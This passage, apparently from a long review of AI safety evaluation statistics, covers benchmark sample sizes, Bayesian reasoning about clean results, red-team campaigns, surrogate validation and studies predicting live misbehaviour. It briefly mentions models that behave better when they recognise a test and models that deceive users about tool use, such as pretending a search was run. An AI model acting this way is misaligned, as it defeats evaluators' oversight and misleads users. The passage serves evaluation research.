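|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.0 points |
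| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

A thousand new questions give a much better estimate than 10,000 answers to the same hundred. The questions must also differ from one another, but safety benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates. Kaur adjusts for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

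Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 shows how easy it is to confuse a count of prompts with a count of answers. The company took five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that on four prompts the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates from this that the share of such prompts probably lies between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But users receive answers, and readers cannot calculate what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful because the report gives only the number of prompts.

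### Errors that come back every time

On the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the time, presumably because the right response to some requests was to change nothing. Running that agent a thousand times would only have confirmed that rate. Rerunning a test also doesn't remove the error introduced by a judge model with a consistent bias, or by a model that behaves better whenever it recognizes a test.

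Prasad and Makary make the same point about drugs when they defend relying on a single trial. They argue that even four trials can lead to the wrong conclusion if the comparison treatment is outdated or the endpoint is dubious. The argument is sound, although a second trial with a different design could expose a fault that an exact repeat would miss.

The choice of prompts can also cause systematic error. Kaur compared 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots with the prompts in AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and in HarmBench, a similar benchmark. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still imitate deliberate attacks well. But unless evaluators have reason to think the prompts represent real requests,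 a clean result places no upper limit on the rate of harm in use.

### What 520 clean answers are worth

Kaur also calculates how much a result with no harmful answers should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator is deciding whether a model answers harmfully 0.1 per cent or 0.05 per cent of the time. The chance of 520 harmless answers is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59 per cent, at the higher rate and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77 per cent, at the lower.

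Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.77. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator should multiply the odds of the higher rate by this number. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the probability of the higher one falls only from 50 to 44 per cent.

If the two possible harm rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the same clean result is strong evidence for the lower one. It multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.073, which reduces its probability from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. Even a model with the lower rate would produce a clean result only about one time in 14, so an evaluator who saw one should also suspect that the true rate is below both.

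The number of prompts needed, *n*, follows from the same reasoning. The higher rate is *p*₁ and the lower rate is *p*₀.

1. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.
2. The evaluator wants this to be no greater than some threshold τ, such as 0.5 to halve the odds.
3. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]. The inequality reverses because the logarithm in the denominator is negative.
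4. When the rates are small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* must be at least about −ln τ / (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The table shows the results when the lower rate is half the higher one.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds | Higher rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them (τ = 0.5) | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them to a tenth (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
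| Cuts them to a hundredth (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The amount of evidence an evaluator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, an evaluator should release the model only when the odds of danger are no higher than 1 to 100. An evaluator who starts from even odds needs the numbers in the last row to reach that threshold.

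Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most an evaluator could feasibly run. Setting *n* to 100,000, τ to 0.5 and *p*₀ to half of *p*₁ gives a *p*₁ of about 1.4 in 100,000. If the harm is rarer than that, even 100,000 clean answers will not halve the odds. A popular product that received a million such requests a week would still produce about 14 harmful answers at that rate.

The calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent, that each has the same chance of producing harm, and that the scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter rule that counts more answers as harmful would raise the measured rate, perhaps enough for the test to detect it. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the detection limit, because nobody has reliable figures for how often it occurs.

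The ceiling of 100,000 is a judgement about budgets that fits some tests better than others. A large company could probably afford a million short prompts, which would lower the limit to 1.4 in a million. For agents, 100,000 may be too many. At Shi and colleagues' prices for SWE-bench Verified, that many tasks would cost between $143,000 and $187,000. In *Video2World* (2026), where agents build simulations from videos, the two most expensive models cost about $14 per task, or $1.4 million for 100,000. Writing 100,000 situations different enough to count as independent would probably be even harder.

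### Are such tests worthless?

Kaur thinks some critics go too far in concluding that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, because the value of a clean result depends on how common the harm is. A model that answers harmfully 1 per cent of the time has only a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through AdvBench without a harmful answer, so the benchmark is good at ruling out harms that common. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 59 per cent. Kaur recommends that developers report the highest harm rate compatible with their results. For a clean run on AdvBench, that is 0.57 per cent, or about one answer in 174, with 95 per cent confidence.

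This is a good answer to the critics, but one of Kaur's comparisons is misleading. She writes that at a 1 per cent harm rate a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both results favour the lower rate of 0.5 per cent, though her wording suggests they point in opposite directions. A model with a 1 per cent rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers in 520, so one harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.15, compared with 0.073 for none. A single failure counts against the model only when harm is rarer. If the rates compared are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54 and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

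Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. That figure, from Kaur, is for two independent sets of answers. Giving both models the same prompts could reduce the number needed to about a third, but only if the safer model never fails on a prompt that the other one handles safely.

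### A sharper test instead of a larger one

The formula depends on the gap between two rates, which an evaluator can widen by choosing a better test. In Kaur's example, an expert trying to make models misbehave succeeds in 90 per cent of campaigns against dangerous models but only 10 per cent against acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. With a fixed set of prompts and harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean answers.

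An expert's failure to break a model is strong evidence that the model is acceptable only if the expert succeeds much less often against acceptable models than against dangerous ones. If another expert succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns in a row cut the odds that a model is dangerous to 0.13 of their starting value, a slightly smaller reduction than the first expert achieved with one. If an expert breaks both kinds equally often, a failure provides no evidence. These percentages are illustrative, and a single campaign may cost far more than thousands of prompts.

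Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. Evaluators also have to find out how often the method works, which they can do by trying it on a model known to have the dangerous ability, much as a laboratory checks a test on a sample known to be positive. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Even a published rate would be too high if the new model recognized the campaign as a test and the reference model did not.

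CAST was a sharper test in the same sense, because its comparison with a placebo group revealed a danger that the manufacturers' larger body of data had not.

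## Spotify's method for checking test scores against live results

A test can be easy to repeat and good at catching failures but still measure something that makes no difference to users. To check whether the score matters, a developer has to compare changes in it with changes in outcomes in real use. Medical researchers can rarely make more than a couple of dozen such comparisons for one surrogate, because each requires a randomized trial. But many software companies run live experiments all year, and Schultzberg works out how they could use these experiments to decide when a test score is enough.

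### Two effects of every change

A company can estimate how a change to an AI product, such as a new prompt or a different model, affects the test score by testing the old and new versions, and how it affects users by running an A/B test. It may have both estimates for past changes, but for a new change it has only the test-score estimate and needs to know how likely the change is to leave users no better off.

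Schultzberg's example is an invented customer-support agent. An AI judge reads the agent's replies to a set of test tickets and decides whether each one resolves the problem correctly. The live outcome is the share of customers whose problem the agent resolves, meaning that no human has to take over and the customer does not write again within seven days. The company has records of 200 past product changes. Their true effects averaged 0.5 points on the test and 0.05 points on the resolution rate, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.3 points. The squared correlation between the two sets of true effects is 0.6. This is the same measure as the trial-level R² that Buyse and colleagues report for cancer drugs, but calculated across product changes instead of trials.

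Suppose a change raises the test score by *x* points, with a standard error of one point. The company can estimate the risk in four steps.

1. The covariance between the true effects is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09), or about 0.465.
2. The observed score changes have a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from real differences and 1 from noise. Dividing 0.465 by 5 gives 0.093, so each extra point on the test predicts an extra 0.093 points on the resolution rate.
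3. The expected effect on users is therefore 0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5). The true effect varies around this with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points.
4. If the effects follow a bell curve, these two numbers give the probability that the true effect is zero or negative.

| Observed change in test score | Expected change in resolution rate | Chance that the change does not help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
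| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Drop |
| −1 | −0.09 | 66% | Live experiment |
| +0.5 | +0.05 | 41% | Live experiment |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | Live experiment |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

If the company accepts a 10 per cent risk of being wrong, it ships a change without a live experiment when the score rises by at least 2.94 points, and drops one when the score falls by at least 3.02. Under this rule the company ships about 14 per cent of changes on the test alone, drops 6 per cent and runs live experiments on the other 80 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of the shipped changes fail to help, because most of them raise the score by well over 2.94 points.

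A stronger relation would save more experiments, but even with an R² of 0.9, the company would still have to try 57 per cent of its changes on users. Most changes in the example have tiny effects on users, so even a good test often can't show whether those effects are positive or negative.

The limit also doesn't reflect the size of a loss. A change that lowers the resolution rate by a hundredth of a point counts as one mistake, as does one that lowers it by five points. The bell curve makes a five-point loss practically impossible in this example, but a company can't assume that about a real product.

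### Noise in the records

The company doesn't know the true effects of its past changes, only estimates from A/B tests. In the example, each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 points, equal to the standard deviation of the true effects. Noise raises the variance of the observed score changes from 4 to 5 and of the outcome changes from 0.09 to 0.18, but the covariance stays at 0.465. The squared correlation between the observed changes is therefore 0.465² / (5 × 0.18), or 0.24. A manager who saw that figure might well stop using the test scores.

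Schultzberg's correction subtracts the noise variances, which the company can estimate from its own experiments, and recovers the true R² of 0.6. This works only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. The errors may be related if the company scores the same customer sessions it uses to measure the outcome, because a lucky batch of sessions will then raise both measurements. In a simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R² averaged 0.98, although the true value was still 0.6.

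Many companies run live experiments only on changes that did well on an earlier test, so their records leave out the changes that did badly. This can make the relation between test scores and live results look stronger than it is. The remaining scores vary so little that subtracting the noise can remove more variance than the records contain, and in one of Schultzberg's examples the estimated relation rises to 1, the maximum. A company that knows its old selection rule can correct for this.

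Even a clean record of 200 changes leaves a fair amount of uncertainty. Schultzberg simulated many companies that each estimated the rule from their own 200 changes and set a risk limit of 5 per cent. On average, 3 per cent of the changes they shipped failed to help, but 13 per cent of the companies exceeded the limit. When each company had 100 changes, 20 per cent exceeded it.

### A judge that agrees with people nine times in ten

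An AI judge can agree with people about most single answers and still get the direction of a change wrong.

Suppose the support agent resolves 630 of 1,000 test tickets correctly before a change and 650 after it, a true gain of 2.0 percentage points. The judge passes 90 per cent of the old version's correct replies but only 87 per cent of the new version's, perhaps because it marks down their style. It passes 5 per cent of the incorrect replies from either version.

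| Per 1,000 tickets | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 630 | 650 |
| Correct replies that the judge passes | 567 | 565.5 |
| Incorrect replies that the judge passes | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| All replies that the judge passes | 585.5 | 583 |
| Verdicts that are right | 92% | 90% |

The judge's verdicts show a fall of 0.25 points. The judge's accuracy looks good on both versions, and a company that averaged the two accuracy figures would see no reason to worry.

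If the judge passed 90 per cent of correct replies from both versions, its mistakes would only shrink the gain from 2.0 points to 1.7. If they shrank every change by the same proportion, R² would stay the same. The problem arises when the judge is more accurate on one version than the other. To detect this, people have to grade replies from both versions and compare the judge's error rates. This is especially important when a company replaces the model behind its product, because some AI judges favour text from the same model as themselves.

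Even if the judge made no errors, better replies to test tickets may not resolve more problems for real customers.

### Headlines from Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the method on real experiments from a public archive from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. His paper contains no data from Spotify's own products. He took one pair of headlines from each of 183 tests. GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it described what readers would get, without withholding the main point to make them click. The live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

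Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise would have lowered the squared correlation by only about a third. Even after correction for noise, it was just 0.023. At a risk limit of 10 per cent, the rule required a rise of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no change could ship under it and all 183 had to go to a live experiment.

This is reassuring about the rule, which did not approve anything based on an uninformative score. But it is weak evidence about whether AI judges can predict what users do. The judge rated how informative a headline was, while the experiments measured clicks, and a headline may attract clicks because it holds back the point. A judge told to predict clicks might have done much better.

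A relation could also exist within some kinds of headline change despite the low overall figure. Schultzberg sorted the changes into ten classes by the feature that the new headline added or dropped, but each class had only 9 to 27 members, too few to establish a relation or rule one out. Rewriting a headline is also not a change to an AI system, so we have to look at other companies for evidence about AI products.

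### Changes that do not belong together

The rule is valid only within an intervention class. A company that mixes classes can find a strong relation between test scores and live outcomes even when there is none within any class. Suppose its prompt edits lower both the test score and the live outcome by three points on average, while its model replacements raise both by three. Within each group the two effects are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. When the company pools the groups, the gap between their averages adds 9 to both variances and to the covariance, so R² becomes 9² / (10 × 10), or 0.81. This R² reflects only the difference between model replacements and prompt edits, so it doesn't help the company choose between two prompts.

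Schultzberg also simulated a milder case, in which R² was 0.72 in one class, 0.02 in the other and 0.27 when the two were pooled. When he applied the pooled rule to the weaker class with a limit of 5 per cent, about a tenth of the changes shipped, and 10.6 per cent of those failed to help.

A class that nobody has noticed is more dangerous. In another simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group in which the test predicted little. The estimated R² for the whole collection was about right, but 26 per cent of shipped changes failed to help, when the limit was 10 per cent. Schultzberg sensibly advises defining the classes before looking at the data, but this doesn't protect a company from a class it hasn't thought of.

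Comparisons across whole models that differ widely in ability, such as the comparison of ArenaHard with Chatbot Arena's rankings, are an extreme form of pooling.

Researchers at Meta faced this problem with a conversational assistant. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared test results with live results for 489 pairs of versions of the assistant, from 27 experiments. They ran each version on a fixed set of 4,832 examples, and a classifier scored the replies by how likely a user was to return within six hours. The live outcome was the change in users' engagement over seven days.

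In one batch of five experiments, 22 comparisons were between models from different capability tiers. All 22 showed a clear live effect, and the classifier's score favoured the wrong version every time. Before these experiments began, the team had fixed the formula for a composite score, which combines the classifier's score with three other facts about the versions, including whether they belong to the same tier. The composite got all 22 right. The table shows the results of the next eight experiments, using the same formula. A "call" is a comparison in which the score clearly favoured one version.

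| Comparisons | Score | Calls | Right | Wrong direction | Live result unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0 |
| Different tiers (35) | Composite | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Same tier (78) | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 17 |
| Same tier (78) | Composite | 42 | 25 | 0 | 17 |

Nearly all of the composite's large apparent improvement comes from comparisons between tiers, where its accuracy depends mostly on the tier label. In the earlier batch, a version of the formula that kept only the label did very well, and removing the label brought the errors back. Within a tier, the composite made two more correct calls than the classifier, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Meta uses the score to choose among training checkpoints and system prompts, and those comparisons are mostly within one tier.

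Even so, neither score pointed the wrong way in any same-tier comparison, which makes them useful for deciding which versions to test live. Li and colleagues recommend them only for that purpose and advise against automatic launch decisions. They chose to split the results by tier after seeing the outcomes, although every prediction came before its experiment.

### Losing sight of the outcomes

Once a company starts shipping high-scoring changes without live experiments, it stops measuring the outcomes of those changes. It still runs live experiments on changes with middling scores, but test scores may predict live results for those changes and not for the high-scoring ones, for example because developers have found ways to raise the score that don't help users.

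Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, changes that truly raised the test score by more than two points had progressively worse results for users. The company kept shipping about 19 changes a period, and 31 per cent of them failed to help, three times the limit. A statistical monitor on the remaining live experiments detected the problem in only 1.7 per cent of runs.

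The remedy is an audit experiment. The company picks a random share of the changes it would otherwise ship on the test alone, and keeps some users on the old version of each to compare outcomes. Most users get the change immediately, so the audit causes little delay. The choice has to be random because auditing only suspicious changes would not show how often the rule goes wrong overall.

When the simulated company audited 40 per cent of the changes it shipped, it detected the failure in 96 per cent of runs, typically three or four periods after the failure began, and went back to testing everything on users. The number of unhelpful changes it shipped after the failure began fell from 59 to 23 per run. These audits required seven or eight extra experiments a period. A lower audit rate would require fewer experiments but take longer to reveal a problem, and Schultzberg does not specify the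 best rate.

The closest equivalent in medicine is the further study the FDA expects after an accelerated approval. Such a study can be hard to complete once the drug is on sale, because patients can get it without risking a placebo. Users of an online product seldom choose their version, so a company can keep randomizing them after release.

### Predicted and observed misbehaviour

Engagement and resolution rates don't measure safety, but OpenAI has made a more direct comparison. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) reran real conversations with GPT-5.4 to predict how often it would misbehave in ChatGPT, then measured how often it did. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about tool use, and fixed their predictions before looking at the results. They also made predictions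 for earlier GPT-5 models after the fact. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

Their most useful result is about predicting whether the live rate of disallowed content will rise or fall between models. They compared the method with one of OpenAI's usual safety tests, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, on kinds of disallowed content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The reruns predicted the direction correctly in 92 per cent of cases, while the usual test did so in 54 per cent, barely better than chance. This is close to a trial-level check of an ordinary safety benchmark, though the number of cases was small.

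The predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But this figure, too, comes from pooling. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model, so a method can get a high correlation without predicting any change. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model was about as accurate overall as the reruns. The reruns beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, and for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

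The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the live product and the software they used for the reruns. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

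The same AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled both the predicted and the observed misbehaviour. If it misses some kind of flattery before release, it will probably miss the same kind afterwards, and the prediction will look accurate. This resembles the problem of correlated errors in Schultzberg's method. The grader also assesses only what the model wrote, so it doesn't measure what happened to the user afterwards.

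Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict misalignment rates for five OpenAI models. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. In six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, since most WildChat conversations are short chats without tools.

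Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category, which avoids mixing common kinds of misbehaviour with rare ones. The average correlation between the rankings on WildChat and in real use was 0.57. A WildChat ranking could therefore give an outside evaluator some evidence about which model is safer in ordinary chat, but not enough to approve a release.

More companies are beginning to make such comparisons. Schultzberg cites *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), which compares changes in an AI judge's scores with live business results for customer-support agents at the bank Nubank.

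### Eight trials or 200 changes

A company with 200 past changes has far more comparisons to draw on than the surrogates that Buyse and colleagues discuss, which were based on 8 to 22 trials. Estimates from so few trials are imprecise. The R² of 0.85 in HER2-positive breast cancer has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.00. The later figure of 0.46 in colorectal cancer has an interval from 0.24 to 0.68, even though the trials included 16,762 patients.

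But 200 noisy comparisons may estimate R² no better than 22 precise ones. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 changes and a true R² of 0.5, the corrected estimate was typically off by 0.11 when the noise variance was half the variance of the true effects, which is about the standard error that the colorectal interval implies. When the noise variance was twice that of the true effects, the typical error was 0.28, and the estimate was of little use. The analyses differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a company should put some of its users into larger experiments rather than more experiments.

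The published AI studies also have fewer independent comparisons than data points. Meta's 489 pairs come from 27 experiments, and pairs within an experiment often share the same control group. The eight experiments in the table above include one with 36 pairs and three with only one pair each. OpenAI's correlation covers 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, but only three models. None of these studies comes close to Schultzberg's 200 separate changes.

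A company that runs 50 suitable experiments a year needs four years to collect that many, and by then the oldest changes may involve models it no longer uses. It can keep the old results and risk mixing intervention classes, or discard them and accept a less certain estimate.

### Where the method does not reach

The method connects a test score to whatever the company measures in live use, which is often another surrogate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that engagement is not the same as users' welfare. A user who returns to an assistant within six hours may have found it helpful, or may still be looking for an answer. If OpenAI had used Schultzberg's rule to predict thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, it could have stayed within its risk limit and still shipped the flattering version of GPT-4o.

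Optimization pressure also weakens the rule. The calculation assumes that a new change resembles past ones, but a team that knows the threshold can keep adjusting a change until it passes. If a change to the support agent really raises the test score by one point, its chance of scoring above 2.94 by luck is 2.6 per cent. If the team makes 27 trivially different versions and tests each on fresh tickets, the chance that at least one passes is about 51 per cent. A change with a real gain of one point has a 28 per cent chance of not helping users, nearly three times the limit. Retesting the winner on new tickets would remove most of this luck. Audit experiments would also reveal the problem, but only after some of the changes had reached users.

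New kinds of change have no record to rely on. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* about using AI models in place of human participants in an experiment. Nobody can verify that the models' answers are valid surrogates when a treatment is truly novel, so the method is least reliable where it would save the most. The same problem applies to a company's first agent with access to customers' bank accounts, because records of prompt edits to a chatbot would be a poor guide to the agent's effects.

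The method does not work for rare harms, even when the company has plenty of records. Suppose a harm occurs about once in a million conversations, and each live experiment covers a million conversations with the old version and a million with the new. Each version will produce about one case, give or take one. If the true difference between versions has a standard deviation of 0.3 cases per million, chance accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance in the observed differences. With the test noise from the running example, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as about 0.02, close to the figure for Upworthy's headlines. Subtracting the noise would not help much, because a small error in estimating it would be larger than the true variance left over.

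The company would have used 400 million conversations across its 200 experiments and still could not tell a good safety test from a useless one. For a catastrophe that has never happened, it would have no outcomes to compare with its test scores.
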